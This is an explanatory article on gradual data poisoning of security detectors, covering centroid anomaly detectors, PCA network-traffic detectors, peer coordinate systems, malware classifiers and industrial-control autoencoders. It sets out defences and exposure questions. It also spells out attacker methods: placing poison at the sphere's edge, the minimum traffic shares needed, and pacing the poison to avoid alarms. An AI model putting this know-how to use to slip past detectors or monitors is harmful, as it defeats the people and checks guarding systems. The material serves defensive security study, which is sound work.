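# Gradual data poisoning of defensive AI systems and the limits of forensic investigation

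## How defensive systems learn, and what it means to poison one

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds, alters or relabels a machine-learning system's training data to change how the resulting model behaves. Security software is an obvious target because intrusion detectors, malware classifiers and spam filters (all called "detectors" here) take much of their training data from traffic, files and messages that outsiders send. They use this data to learn to separate hostile activity from ordinary activity. In gradual poisoning, often called a "boiling frog" attack, the attacker spreads the manipulation over many rounds of training and keeps each change small enough to pass as normal. The detector misses more and more attacks but shows no obvious fault, and investigators called in after a breach may not find the cause.

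The standard vocabulary comes from a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2. The current final edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. It distinguishes this from model poisoning, in which the adversary tampers with the model's parameters directly. In November 2026, NIST released a draft successor that concentrates on attacks against AI agents, with comments open until 18 December 2026.

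### A detector that retrains every week

Suppose a mid-sized company runs a network intrusion detector. For every connection on the network, the detector receives a short record of which machines took part, how long the connection lasted, and how much data moved in each direction. It turns the record into a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Every Sunday night the company retrains the detector, updating its model with recent data.

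Such a detector can learn in two ways. One design trains on traffic that the company presumes harmless, builds a statistical picture of normal behaviour, and treats traffic that is far from that picture as suspicious. This can catch attacks that nobody has seen before, but it also raises alarms about anything new. The other design trains on examples labelled "attack" or "harmless". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, which produces a boundary between attacks and ordinary traffic. In both designs, the boundary comes from the training examples rather than from rules a person wrote, so anyone who can change the examples can move it.

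The company retrains its detector because its network changes. Staff switch to a new video-call service, a new backup system copies gigabytes at night, and attackers pick up new tools. Drift is this change over time in the data a detector receives, whether or not an attacker causes it. According to *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026), which deals with network intrusion detectors, drift leaves the learned boundary out of date, and the detector then raises more false alarms or misses more attacks. Shifts in harmless traffic alone often cause a sharp rise in false alarms. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes drift in attack detection as permanent and partly adversarial, affecting attacks and background traffic at the same time. Drift helps a poisoner because it leads the company to expect the boundary to move a little every week.

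Retraining can go wrong even when nobody interferes. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) argues that a drift alarm shows that traffic has changed, but not that the newly trained model is better than the one in service. In experiments on three public datasets, increasing the new model's training data from 512 to 2,000 examples per class improved its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on attacks and the accuracy on harmless traffic) by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points. Still, giving up retraining looks like a poor answer, because in thirteen separate runs that replayed real traffic in time order, always installing the new model did at least as well as never updating.

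How the company retrains its model affects how long bad data can do harm. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) lists the main options: train a new model from scratch on each recent window of data, update the existing model without resetting it, or, where labels are scarce, have the system label new data itself. A poisoned example drops out of training once a moving window has passed it, but its influence can last longer if the model is updated without a reset. Some systems also store old examples and mix them into every update so the model does not forget them. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) warns that a single corruption in such a store carries forward into later updates. Labels produced by the system have a similar weakness, since a connection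 it wrongly passes as harmless can later become a training example of harmless traffic.

### Where the training data come from

The company in the example has perhaps three sources of training data: its own traffic, its analysts' verdicts on alarms, and a vendor's feed of known attacks. Anyone who can send a packet to one of the company's public servers can add to the traffic. The analysts' verdicts mostly cover connections that raised an alarm, so an attack that raised none may never get a human label. The feed depends on the vendor's own sources.

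Malware classifiers are even more exposed. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, cite an estimate of about 560,000 new malware samples a day, a volume that has pushed vendors from manual analysis to automated collection and retraining. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers can submit their own files to the shared platforms that feed these pipelines. Antivirus signatures or other outside methods then supply the labels. Even careful selection of training samples can favour an attacker. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026), the defender retrains the classifier by adding the samples that have drifted furthest from its existing training data. This is a sensible response to drift, but it lets an attacker get samples into the training set by making them look unusual.

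Many organisations train their models on data from outside sources they cannot vouch for. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers on poisoning, explains that they do this because collecting and labelling data takes more time and money than they can spare. Detectors also need outside data because they have to learn what attackers are doing now, and only attackers can provide current examples.

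### Two error rates, and why accuracy hides one of them

A detector can miss an attack or raise a false alarm. The missed-attack rate, also called the false negative rate, is the share of real attacks that it labels harmless. Recall is the share of real attacks that it catches. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless connections that it labels as attacks. Overall accuracy counts both kinds of mistake, but because attacks are rare, it mostly reflects how well the detector classifies harmless traffic.

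Suppose someone reviewed 100,000 of the company's connections, correctly determined whether each was an attack, and found 1,000 attacks. The table compares the detector at the start of the year with two versions of it six months later.

| | January | July, more attacks missed | July, more attacks missed and fewer false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 950 | 900 | 900 |
| Attacks missed | 50 | 100 | 100 |
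| False alarms | 990 | 990 | 891 |
| Harmless connections passed | 98,010 | 98,010 | 98,109 |
| Missed-attack rate | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 98.96% | 98.91% | 99.01% |

The missed-attack rate doubles in both July columns. Accuracy falls by 0.05 percentage points in one column but rises in the other, because there are 99 fewer false alarms and only 50 more missed attacks. A manager who watched accuracy and complaints about false alarms would conclude that the detector had improved.

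Something close to this happened in an experiment by Dolejš and colleagues, who added malicious files, disguised and wrongly labelled as harmless, to the data feeding a malware classifier. In the most damaging case, the poison made up 2.85% of the data. The missed-attack rate rose from 5.3% to 14.0%, while the false alarm rate fell from 3.2% to 0.9%. Accuracy dropped from 95.8% to 92.6% because half of the test set was malware. If only one file in a hundred had been malicious, the same error rates would have raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.9%.

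The area under the curve, a more sophisticated metric, would not have helped either. It measures how well a model ranks malicious files above harmless ones across all thresholds, and it stayed at 0.992. The alarm threshold rose from 0.60 to 0.79, so much of the damage seems to have come from the change in threshold and little from the ranking itself. The experiment used a reduced set of 12,500 files and a single round of poisoning, so it shows how a poisoned detector's errors can shift but not what many small rounds would do.

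### What the attacker wants

The literature sorts poisoning by three aims, which have slightly different names in the NIST taxonomy, the survey by Cinà and colleagues, and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025).

An attacker may want to reduce a system's accuracy in general, which NIST calls availability poisoning because it makes the system useless to its owners. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early case in which researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email. The spam filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block real mail. Vassilev and colleagues think that monitoring standard performance metrics will usually reveal such an attack, since the loss of accuracy is large.

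Targeted poisoning aims to worsen a model's performance on one kind of input without affecting the rest. The company's detector might keep catching password guessing and network scans but stop detecting one method of smuggling data out. If that method accounts for 20 of the 1,000 attacks in the table, and the detector goes from missing one of the 20 to missing all of them, total misses rise from 50 to 69. An attacker who uses only that method would then go undetected. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) summarises an experiment on a simple malware classifier that showed this pattern. With 15% of the training data contaminated, the classifier missed over 80% of the chosen malware but detected other malware almost as well as before. Fifteen per cent is a lot of data to control, though. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning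 notoriously hard to defend against, and cite an impossibility result for defences when the target is a whole subgroup of inputs.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular sequence of bytes in a file. During training, the model learns to associate the trigger with "harmless", and the attacker later adds the trigger to any input they want the model to let through. The attacker therefore has to influence both the training data and the later input, a requirement that Vassilev and colleagues find in no other class of attack. But ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor, because no test example contains the trigger.

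These categories fit detectors less neatly than they fit image classifiers. Vassilev and colleagues classify one attack on detectors in industrial plants as availability poisoning. In this attack, the attacker imitates faulty sensor signals during retraining so that the detector later misses real attacks. But under the definition Cinà and colleagues use, hostile activity that escapes detection while the system otherwise runs normally is an *integrity* violation. For whoever runs the detector, knowing which errors increased, and on which inputs, is probably more useful than knowing which category applies.

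An attacker pursuing any of the three aims can use false labels or correct ones. In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels of training examples but not their contents, so someone who rechecks the examples can in principle find the false labels. In clean-label poisoning, the labels are correct, so a human checker sees nothing wrong. In the running example, the attacker could send the company odd but harmless traffic that resembles an attack planned for later. An analyst would be right to mark it "harmless", but it would still move the boundary. Clean labels make the attacker's job harder. Vassilev and colleagues report that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples, and when Dolejš and colleagues gave their disguised files the correct label, the classifier's performance stayed stable.

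### Poisoning and evasion

Most attempts to get past a detector do not involve poisoning. In an evasion attack, the adversary changes only the input, for example by repackaging a malicious file or slowing down a scan until the existing detector misses it. Poisoning changes the model, so an attack may get through without any disguise. An investigator can therefore start by testing the attack on older and current versions of the detector. If last year's version catches it and this year's does not, the model has changed in a way that affects detection, but drift or a clumsy update can also cause this.

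Evasion and poisoning can overlap, because an input that evades the detector may later be added to its training set. Dolejš and colleagues used evasion techniques to make their poison, and tested them on a substitute model because they assumed no access to the defender's. The heaviest modifications caused the substitute to classify 50.8% of the malicious files as harmless, and the lightest only 2.9%, but the lightest did the most damage as poison. How well a sample evades detection therefore seems to be a poor guide to how much harm it does in training.

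### What changes when the poisoning is slow

The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It does not classify them by pace, and its index has no entry for gradual poisoning. An attacker can pursue any of the three aims slowly. Vassilev and colleagues do note that the real poisoning incidents they list, including campaigns against a spam filter and a malware-scanning service, all relied on models that their owners kept updating.

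Go back to the table and let the missed-attack rate climb from 5% to 10% over 25 weekly retrainings, by a fifth of a percentage point each time. Out of 1,000 attacks, that is two more misses per week. Chance alone would typically move the count by seven to nine in either direction, even if the company knew about every attack, which it does not. So no single round looks wrong. Each new model performs about as well as the one it replaces, and a check that compares only those two will pass it every time. (How the small shifts add up inside the model is a mathematical question with fairly precise answers for simple detectors.)

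Robotics has a loose parallel that doesn't involve poisoning. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) reports on simulated robots whose sensor data drifted at different rates. Below a certain intensity, the monitoring systems absorbed the drift and never raised an alarm. At some intermediate intensities, one robot fell over before any monitor had enough evidence to react.

Gradual poisoning may also leave investigators without their usual starting point, an event such as a stolen password or a strange login. The company has 25 training rounds that all passed their checks, and thousands of examples that each looked ordinary on arrival. The breach that prompts the inquiry may come months after the first poisoned example, and traceback (following a model's error back to the data that caused it) then has to cover the whole period.

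## How small, repeated changes to training data move a detector

The simplest detector that researchers have analysed for slow poisoning consists of a centre and a radius. It averages its training examples, then treats anything too far from the average as an attack. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) calculated how many examples an attacker needs to move that average to a chosen point, and when no number is enough. Few products are this simple, although several well-known research systems for intrusion detection have used the method. The calculation is still useful because it shows how the difficulty of an attack depends on how much old data operators keep and how much they accept from any one source.

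### A centre and a radius

The detector represents each web request as a point whose coordinates are the request's measurements. It computes the mean of n training points, accepts a new point as harmless if it lies within a distance r of the mean, and raises an alarm otherwise. Only accepted points join the training data, and each one shifts the mean a little. An operator sets r by hand, and it stays fixed.

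Kloft and Laskov assume that the detector starts from clean data and updates after every accepted point. Their attacker can add new points but can't alter or delete old ones. They also assume the attacker always knows the exact position of the mean. This favors the attacker, but they argue that anyone who can watch the same traffic can estimate the mean fairly well.

The attacker wants to get one particular attack past the detector, but it lies outside the sphere of accepted points and would raise an alarm. The attacker therefore first sends points just inside the sphere, on the side facing the attack. Each time the detector accepts one, the mean moves slightly and the sphere moves with it, so the next point can lie a little further out. Eventually the sphere covers the attack. If the attack starts at distance d from the mean, the mean has to move by D = d − r, where r is the sphere's radius.

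### What each point achieves

If the detector discards old data as new data arrives, n stays fixed. In the version that Kloft and Laskov solve exactly, the detector adds each new point x and removes one point's worth of weight at the current mean c, so the new mean is c + (x − c)/n. The detector accepts only points within distance r of c, so the attacker makes the most progress by placing x at distance r in the direction of the attack. This moves the mean by r/n. The step never shrinks, because the attacker places every point relative to the latest mean. A shift of D therefore takes nD/r points.

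A detector that keeps all its training points becomes harder to move as it accumulates more of them. The first attack point moves its mean by at most r/(n + 1), the next by at most r/(n + 2), and so on. After i points the total shift is at most r × ln(1 + i/n), so moving the mean a distance D takes at least n(e^(D/r) − 1) points. Kloft and Laskov credit this exponential result to Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph (2006) and give a new proof.

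The table gives the cost for n = 1,000 when every new point comes from the attacker.

| Shift needed | Points, if the detector forgets | Points, if it never forgets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18r | 180 | about 200 |
| r | 1,000 | about 1,720 |
| 3r | 3,000 | about 19,100 |
| 5r | 5,000 | about 147,400 |

A long memory protects well against attacks that look very different from ordinary traffic, but hardly at all against attacks close to the sphere. It also stops the detector from following legitimate changes in traffic, which the company in the running example retrains to do. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise, since doubling the window size n doubles the effort an attack takes.

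The speed of the attack also depends on which old point the detector drops. If it drops a random point, the mean still moves by r/n on average. Many real systems drop the oldest point, which helps the attacker. The oldest point dates from when the mean had moved less, so replacing it with a new one moves the mean by more than r/n. Under this rule, the attacker needs about 1,670 points to shift the mean by 3r, instead of 3,000.

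A defender could instead drop the old point most similar to the new one, to keep the training data varied. Kloft and Laskov simulated this rule with 100 training points and found that the mean again moved at a steady rate. The rate rose with the number of measurements per point, and with many measurements the rule was even less secure than the simple one.

The company in the running example retrains once a week, not after every connection. The detector therefore checks all of a week's points against the same sphere, and no point it accepts for training can lie further than r from the centre. Even if the attacker supplied a whole week's training data, the mean would move by no more than r, so a shift of 3r needs at least three retrainings. An attacker with a distant target therefore has to go slowly, even if they don't care about stealth.

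### When the attacker supplies only part of the data

Ordinary traffic keeps arriving during an attack, and it pulls the mean back. Let v be the attacker's share of the new training points, and suppose the mean has already moved by D. An attack point pushes it forward by r/n. An ordinary point comes, on average, from around the original centre, so it pulls the mean back by D/n. The expected movement per new point is

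(v × r − (1 − v) × D) / n.

This is positive at first, shrinks as D grows, and reaches zero when D = r × v/(1 − v). An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can expect to move the mean by at most 0.053r, one who supplies 10% by 0.11r, and one who supplies half by r. If the attacker needs to move the mean further than that, Kloft and Laskov write, "the attack fails even with infinite effort".

The window size n affects how quickly the mean reaches the limit, but not the limit itself. With n = 1,000 and a 10% share, the mean covers nine-tenths of the distance after about 2,560 new points, of which the attacker sends about 256. A detector that never discards old points has the same limit but approaches it more slowly. The limit is also the same for a detector that retrains every week on that week's data alone. Its mean moves by v × r in the first week, by a further v² × r in the second, and so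 on, and these steps again add up to r × v/(1 − v).

These figures are averages, and a single run can land on either side of them, though by less as n grows. In a simulation with a 5% share and a window of 100,000 points, the mean stayed close to the formula over 500,000 new points. (Readers who check the original should know that one line compares v/(1 − v) with the distance from the centre to the attack. The relevant distance runs from the edge of the sphere, as in the paper's table of results.)

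The limit depends on two assumptions that an operator should question. The first is that the average of ordinary traffic stays at the original centre. If the company's own traffic is drifting towards the attack, that drift produces part of the shift without any effort from the attacker.

The other assumption is that the detector keeps accepting all ordinary traffic. Once the sphere has moved far enough, some ordinary points fall outside it and the detector rejects them. The attacker's share of the accepted data then rises, and the mean moves faster. The limit is therefore reliable only for small shifts. For a shift of 3r, the formula gives a required share of 75%, but ordinary traffic that began within r of the centre would lie entirely outside the sphere long before then.

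This acceleration is visible because every rejected ordinary point is a false alarm. Kloft and Laskov therefore propose that the operator halt updates and return to a safe version if the false alarm rate exceeds a set level. With this stop rule, the mathematical limit rises only slightly, from 0.053r to 0.058r for a 5% share and a maximum false alarm rate of 0.5%.

The formula also supports capping each source's share of the training data. With a cap of 1%, an attacker who has one source can shift the mean by about 0.01r, while an attacker with ten sources can shift it by 0.11r. The cap is therefore only as effective as the defender's ability to tell sources apart, and attackers can get network addresses cheaply. The shift depends on the attacker's share of the data the detector trains on, so a few requests that would be a negligible share of a busy site's traffic could make up a large part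 of the training data for a little-used server.

### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web requests at a German research institute, Fraunhofer FIRST, and drew 2,950 of them at random to represent normal traffic. They took 69 attack examples, covering 20 real exploits, from Metasploit, a standard security-testing toolkit. The detector described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. Kloft and Laskov set r so that about one normal request in a thousand raised an alarm.

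Kloft and Laskov first let the attacker supply all the new data, and used the rule that drops the old point most similar to each new one. The detector started with 250 training points, and the attacker had to replace between 2% and 35% of them to get an exploit accepted, depending on the exploit. Each new point moved the mean by about half of r/n, a shortfall they attribute to the approximations needed to turn ideal points into real requests.

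So few points were enough because the exploits lay close to the sphere. With 1,000 training points, the nearest exploit was 0.058r outside it and the furthest was 0.179r. These distances fall in the top row of the table above, where a long memory gives almost no protection. The limit for an attacker who controls only part of the traffic looks much more useful here. It predicts that the attacker needs 5.5% of the traffic to get the nearest exploit accepted and 15.2% for the furthest.

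Simulated attacks agreed with the predictions. Against the furthest exploit, where the predicted share was 15.2%, the attacker failed with 14% of the data and succeeded with 16%. Against the nearest, where it was 5.5%, the attacker failed with 4.5% and succeeded with 6%. Kloft and Laskov think that generating so much traffic would be prohibitively expensive on a highly visible site, but they don't consider the traffic share a sufficient defence by itself because it is passive.

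The stop rule's permitted false alarm rate has to be low enough to catch the attack, but not so low that updates are off most of the time. In their setting, a rate of 0.5% did not disturb normal operation. They suggest holding back new training data for a period such as 24 hours and measuring the false alarm rate on it before the detector learns from it.

The agreement between theory and experiment is impressive, but the experiment used a small sample from one institute and exactly the kind of detector the theory describes. The evidence for neural-network detectors comes mostly from attack experiments rather than formulas. The general lesson about shares probably applies to other settings better than the exact percentages do.

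### Tilting a model of network traffic

With a different kind of detector, an attacker can also do damage without moving the average much. This detector watches the links of a large network using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested it on traffic from Abilene, an American research network with 12 main nodes.

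Every five minutes the detector receives the traffic volume on each of 54 links and treats these values as the coordinates of a point. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so four directions account for most of the variation, and the detector uses these four as its model of normal traffic. It splits each new measurement into a part that lies along the four directions and a remainder, and raises an alarm if the squared length of the remainder passes a threshold. A denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with traffic, leaves a large remainder because it increases the volume on the links along one route, a combination rare in normal traffic.

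To prepare for such a flood, the attacker sends junk traffic along the same route while the detector collects its training data. The amount has to vary, because a constant extra volume would only change the average, which the detector subtracts before computing its directions. Irregular bursts make the traffic on all the route's links rise and fall together. PCA fits its directions to this kind of variation, so one of the four tilts towards the route. The detector then treats part of the later flood as normal. If the flood originally lay at right angles to the model, a tilt of 45 degrees halves the squared remainder, and 60 degrees cuts it to a quarter.

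On clean data the detector missed 4% of simulated floods. Adding an average of 4% more traffic to the links on the route doubled the miss rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. Using more than four directions did not help. *Antidote*, a fuller study of the same attack by Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), reports a rise from 3.67% to 28% for the same 10% of extra traffic. At either rate, the detector still caught most floods, although an attacker could try again in the next five-minute window.

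These figures assume an attacker who controls one entry point to the network, sees the current traffic there, and adds most junk when traffic is already high. An attacker who adds junk at random does worse. Rubinstein and colleagues also modeled an attacker with complete knowledge of every link, including future traffic. This attacker raised the missed-attack rate to 38% by adding 10% extra traffic, and to over 90% by adding 30%. In this model, the best place for the junk is along the route of the planned flood, where an attacker with one entry point would put it anyway.

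Some of the detector's weakness existed before any poisoning. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson's 2010 dissertation covering the same detector, found that traffic between Chicago and Los Angeles consistently left small remainders, so floods on that route had a good chance of going undetected. *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, by Ringberg, Soule and colleagues, found such detectors difficult to tune even without an attacker. Poor results from such a detector are therefore weak evidence of poisoning.

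### Three weeks of slow growth

The attacks described so far poisoned a single week of training data. In the gradual version, the detector retrains every week on the previous week's traffic, after discarding whatever it flagged as abnormal. The attacker adds a little junk traffic at first and increases it each week. Because last week's model has already shifted slightly toward the junk, it accepts more of this week's junk, and the next model shifts further.

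When the attacker increased traffic on the chosen links by 5% a week, the missed-attack rate reached 50% after three weeks. At 15% a week, it passed 70% in the same time. Increases of 1% or 2% a week also succeeded but took many weeks longer. At the three slower rates, the detector rejected only about 5% of the junk traffic. At 15%, it rejected much more at first, but after about a month the accumulated poison had trained it to accept the junk traffic.

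These multi-week tests used artificial traffic. Rubinstein and colleagues had six months of real Abilene data, but it changed so much from week to week that the detector was unreliable even without an attack. They instead generated data with stable weekly patterns, which they argue should have been an easy case for the detector. That is a fair argument that the detector is weak, but the tests are less informative about how an attacker would fare on a real network, where ordinary drift might hide the poisoning or undo it.

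The saving in volume is also smaller than "5% a week" suggests. Three weeks of 5% growth add up to about 16% more traffic on the affected links, and a one-week attack needed about 18% for the same 50% chance of success. On this reading, patience mainly buys smaller weekly changes. (In Nelson's description, the growth rate applies to the junk itself and not to total traffic on the links, in which case the final volume depends on how much the attacker sends in the first week.)

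### A model that discounts extremes

Rubinstein and colleagues also built a defence called ANTIDOTE, which keeps the idea of a few normal directions but changes how the detector finds them. Ordinary PCA measures variation by squaring each value's distance from the mean, so a few extreme values can dominate. ANTIDOTE instead uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the values' distances from their own median.

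The values 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have a standard deviation of 1.6 and a median absolute deviation of 1. Replacing 12 with 100 raises the standard deviation to 40.5 but leaves the median absolute deviation at 1. In general, an attacker needs to control half the values to push the median absolute deviation arbitrarily far, though smaller amounts of poison can still move it somewhat.

ANTIDOTE also changes how the alarm threshold is set. The original detector assumes that the remainders roughly follow a normal distribution, but the Abilene data had more large remainders than a normal distribution would produce. ANTIDOTE instead uses medians to fit a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values. The two changes depend on each other. With the new directions and the old threshold, the detector would have flagged far too much normal traffic.

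In one illustration, heavy poisoning by the all-knowing attacker swung the main direction found by ordinary PCA towards the target route, but turned ANTIDOTE's only slightly. When the more realistic attacker added 10% extra traffic, the balance between missed attacks and false alarms got slightly worse for ANTIDOTE and much worse for the original detector. Nelson reports that ANTIDOTE protected nearly all routes better and rejected more of the poisoned training data.

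The method performed slightly worse on clean data, a loss Nelson calls insignificant. It also takes more computing, because no efficient exact solution exists and the program has to search through many candidate directions. For this detector the trade-off seems worthwhile. But the defence works by discounting unusual values, so it is less effective against an attacker who can make the poison common enough or ordinary enough.

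### Small lies in a network of peers

Researchers have found the same weakness outside intrusion detection. In a network coordinate system, each computer has a position on an imaginary map, and the distance between two computers on the map estimates how long a message takes to travel between them. File-sharing programs use such maps to choose nearby partners. Each computer updates its position using reports from others, so a dishonest member can distort the map. Designers therefore added filters that reject implausible reports.

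In *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, Chan-Tin, Heorhiadi and colleagues got around the filters by lying in steps too small to trigger them. They tested one filter on PlanetLab, a worldwide research network, with attackers making up 5% of the computers. The typical estimate was wrong by 11% without an attack, 28% after two hours of small lies, and 57% after fourteen hours. By then each attacker had contacted a given victim only about ten times, so an attack in small steps can still be quick when updates come every ten seconds.

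The filter compared each report with reports it had already accepted, much as the centroid detector compares each point with a mean that earlier points have moved. An alarm that adjusts to drift can have the same problem. Two other defences did no better: one used a core of trusted computers to set the filter, and the other used witnesses to vouch for each position. Against the trusted core, the attackers split the map into two separate groups while the typical error barely rose, so an operator who watched only that error would have seen little wrong.

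Kloft and Laskov's limit suggests that a filter that rejects bad inputs by statistics or reputation needs either a steady supply of honest data that the attacker can't outweigh or a reference that doesn't move with the data. Chan-Tin and colleagues go further and conclude that no system relying only on such a filter can be secure, but three broken defences are not enough to prove that.

### Speed, volume and the risk of being noticed

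An attacker who slows down sends less poison at any one time but usually needs more in total. Kloft and Laskov's formula gives the increase. The table assumes the furthest exploit in their tests, which needs a shift of 0.18r, and a detector with a window of 1,000 points.

| Attacker's share of new data | New points before the attack passes | Points the attacker sends |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 180 | 180 |
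| 50% | about 400 | about 200 |
| 20% | about 1,590 | about 320 |
| 16% | about 3,450 | about 550 |
| 14% | never, on average | no number is enough |

Between the last two rows, waiting longer stops helping the attacker. At 14%, ordinary traffic pulls the mean back as fast as the attacker pushes it. This limits how slow a gradual attack on this kind of detector can be. The attacker has to keep the poison above a minimum share until the real attack goes through, because the poison's effect fades once the attacker stops.

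These figures apply only if the attacker places every point exactly on the edge of the sphere, which requires knowing precisely where the edge is. A point slightly too far out has no effect on the mean and raises an alarm. A cautious attacker who aims for half the radius gets half the movement from each point. With full control, the attacker then needs 360 points instead of 180. With partial control, the minimum share of training data the attacker must supply rises from about 15% to about 26%, and a source that supplies a quarter of a detector's training data is much easier to spot.

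In the PCA experiments, the attack worked fastest when the junk traffic grew by 15% a week, but the detector rejected much of the early junk, and each rejection raised an alarm that someone might investigate. Rubinstein and colleagues judge that growth of 2% to 5% a week serves the attacker best. Even at those rates, the detector rejected about a twentieth of the junk, so the attack still raised some alarms. An analyst who investigated one would find a five-minute burst of meaningless traffic on a single route, weeks before the flood the attacker was preparing.

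## Which systems are exposed, and what experiments and incidents show

A detector is vulnerable to gradual poisoning when someone outside the operator's control can repeatedly add data to its training set. How vulnerable it is depends mostly on who can add data, how often the model retrains, whether it labels its own training data, and how much of that data can come from one source. An operator can usually get these details from the vendor or the people who run the data pipeline.

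### Questions to ask about one system

More people can put data into training than is often apparent. Besides the outsiders, analysts and feed vendor already mentioned, the company in the running example must also count anyone who can edit the machine that stores old training examples. These people can change contents and labels directly, so they don't need to be as patient as an outsider. It therefore helps to list them separately from people who can only send data.

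New data cannot change a model that never retrains, although someone may have poisoned the model before delivery. Weekly retraining gives an attacker 52 opportunities a year to influence the model. A vendor that retrains twice a year gives an attacker fewer chances to change the model gradually, but its detector becomes more outdated between updates.

Many systems label their own training data, though nobody calls it labelling. If the operator removes everything that raised an alarm and trains the detector on the rest as normal traffic, the detector has in effect labelled that traffic harmless. Nobody checks the examples just below the alarm threshold, which are the ones a gradual attacker sends.

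The amount one source can contribute is the easiest of these to misjudge. *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* (Patel, 2021) describes tests at the security company F-Secure on a model that counts how often one program starts another. Microsoft Word starting a command prompt, for example, is rare and a strong sign of a phishing attack. The model adds up counts from many computers and sorts the launches into numbered categories, with the most ordinary 90% in category 1. Falsifying the counts from one computer out of 3,149 was enough to move rare, suspicious launches into category 1 or 2.

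Giving every computer equal weight failed as a defence, and so did discarding the highest 10% of the counts for each pair of programs. At most five honest computers had reported any one of the chosen pairs, so each pair had at most six counts including the attacker's. Ten percent of six is less than one, so no counts were discarded. Discarding the highest half of the counts or using the median did work, and kept the chosen pairs in category 4 or 5.

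The attacker controlled 0.03% of the computers but at least a sixth of those that reported the relevant behaviour. An operator should therefore estimate a source's share of the examples that resemble a plausible attack, as well as its share of the whole training set.

Judged by these questions, the company's detector is fairly exposed. Strangers can send it data, it retrains every week, it treats traffic that raised no alarm as harmless, and an attacker with several addresses could get around a per-source limit.

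### Industrial control systems: two opposite results in one year

The most detailed experiments on gradual poisoning of neural networks concern industrial control systems, which run physical processes such as water treatment. Sensors report to a dedicated computer, which opens valves and starts pumps. If an attacker makes a sensor report that a full tank is nearly empty, the computer keeps filling the tank until it overflows. A detector monitors the same readings and raises an alarm if they don't fit together in the usual way.

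The detector in these experiments is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. Because it is trained only on data from normal operation, it reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly. It raises an alarm when the reconstruction error stays above a threshold for several readings in a row.

Most of the data come from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a scaled-down plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The plant's public dataset records 51 sensor and equipment values every second over seven days of normal operation and four days that included 36 attacks.

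*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, February 2020) reported that such a detector resisted gradual poisoning. The attacker controlled the sensor used in the attack and knew everything about the detector, including when it retrained. The detector retrained only on data that had raised no alarm, so each poisoned sample had to look normal to the current model.

The experiments used two methods to compute the poison. One moved the false readings in a straight line from normal values towards the planned attack, taking smaller steps whenever a reading raised an alarm. The other worked backwards through the training process to estimate which change in the poison would most reduce the detector's error on the attack.

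Neither method could hide any of the ten attacks at full strength. When the researchers weakened the attacks, four went undetected, including one that needed no poison because its error was already below the threshold. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped the other three, and halving the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 stopped the one that needed no poison. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that detectors of this kind "cannot easily be manipulated".

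By December the same two researchers, now working with Battista Biggio, had much more success. In Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, the straight-line method hid all seven attacks they tried when the detector examined two readings at a time, using between one and eleven poison samples, each a stretch of false readings. With windows of 10, 20 or 30 readings, it still hid six of the seven, using up to 39 samples. The other method also worked in most settings.

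The December paper doesn't discuss the February result, so any explanation has to come from comparing the set-ups. One difference is in the attacks. In February, the researchers used recordings in which the false readings often went far beyond anything in the training data. In December, they left out three attacks on pressure and flow sensors, including the most extreme ones, and kept seven on water-level sensors. They recreated these seven by applying the same kinds of change to normal data.

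The two papers also measure the size of an attack differently. The February figures for the recorded attacks approximate how far a false reading lies outside the normal range, while the December figures give its distance from the true reading. An attack can be large by the December measure and still use only values the detector has seen before. In both papers, tests on artificial wave signals showed that false readings inside the normal range were easier to hide than readings above the usual peak. This probably explains much of the difference in their results.

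The attacker also had a better starting point in December. The February recordings contained only the false values, so the researchers did not know what the sensor would have shown without the attack. They had to work back from the attack to something that raised no alarm. The recreated attacks included the true readings, so the straight-line method could start from those.

Retraining also changed. In February, the researchers added the poison to a training set ten times as long as the attack. In December, they combined it with only the last part of the old data, which may have given the poison more influence, but they report that other mixtures needed more samples and did not change the overall findings.

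The number of sensors does not seem to explain the difference. The February detector resisted poisoning for two attacks on the first tank once it used four particular measurements. The December detector used the same four measurements and the same threshold, but a few samples were enough to poison it, so extra sensors alone are not a reliable defense.

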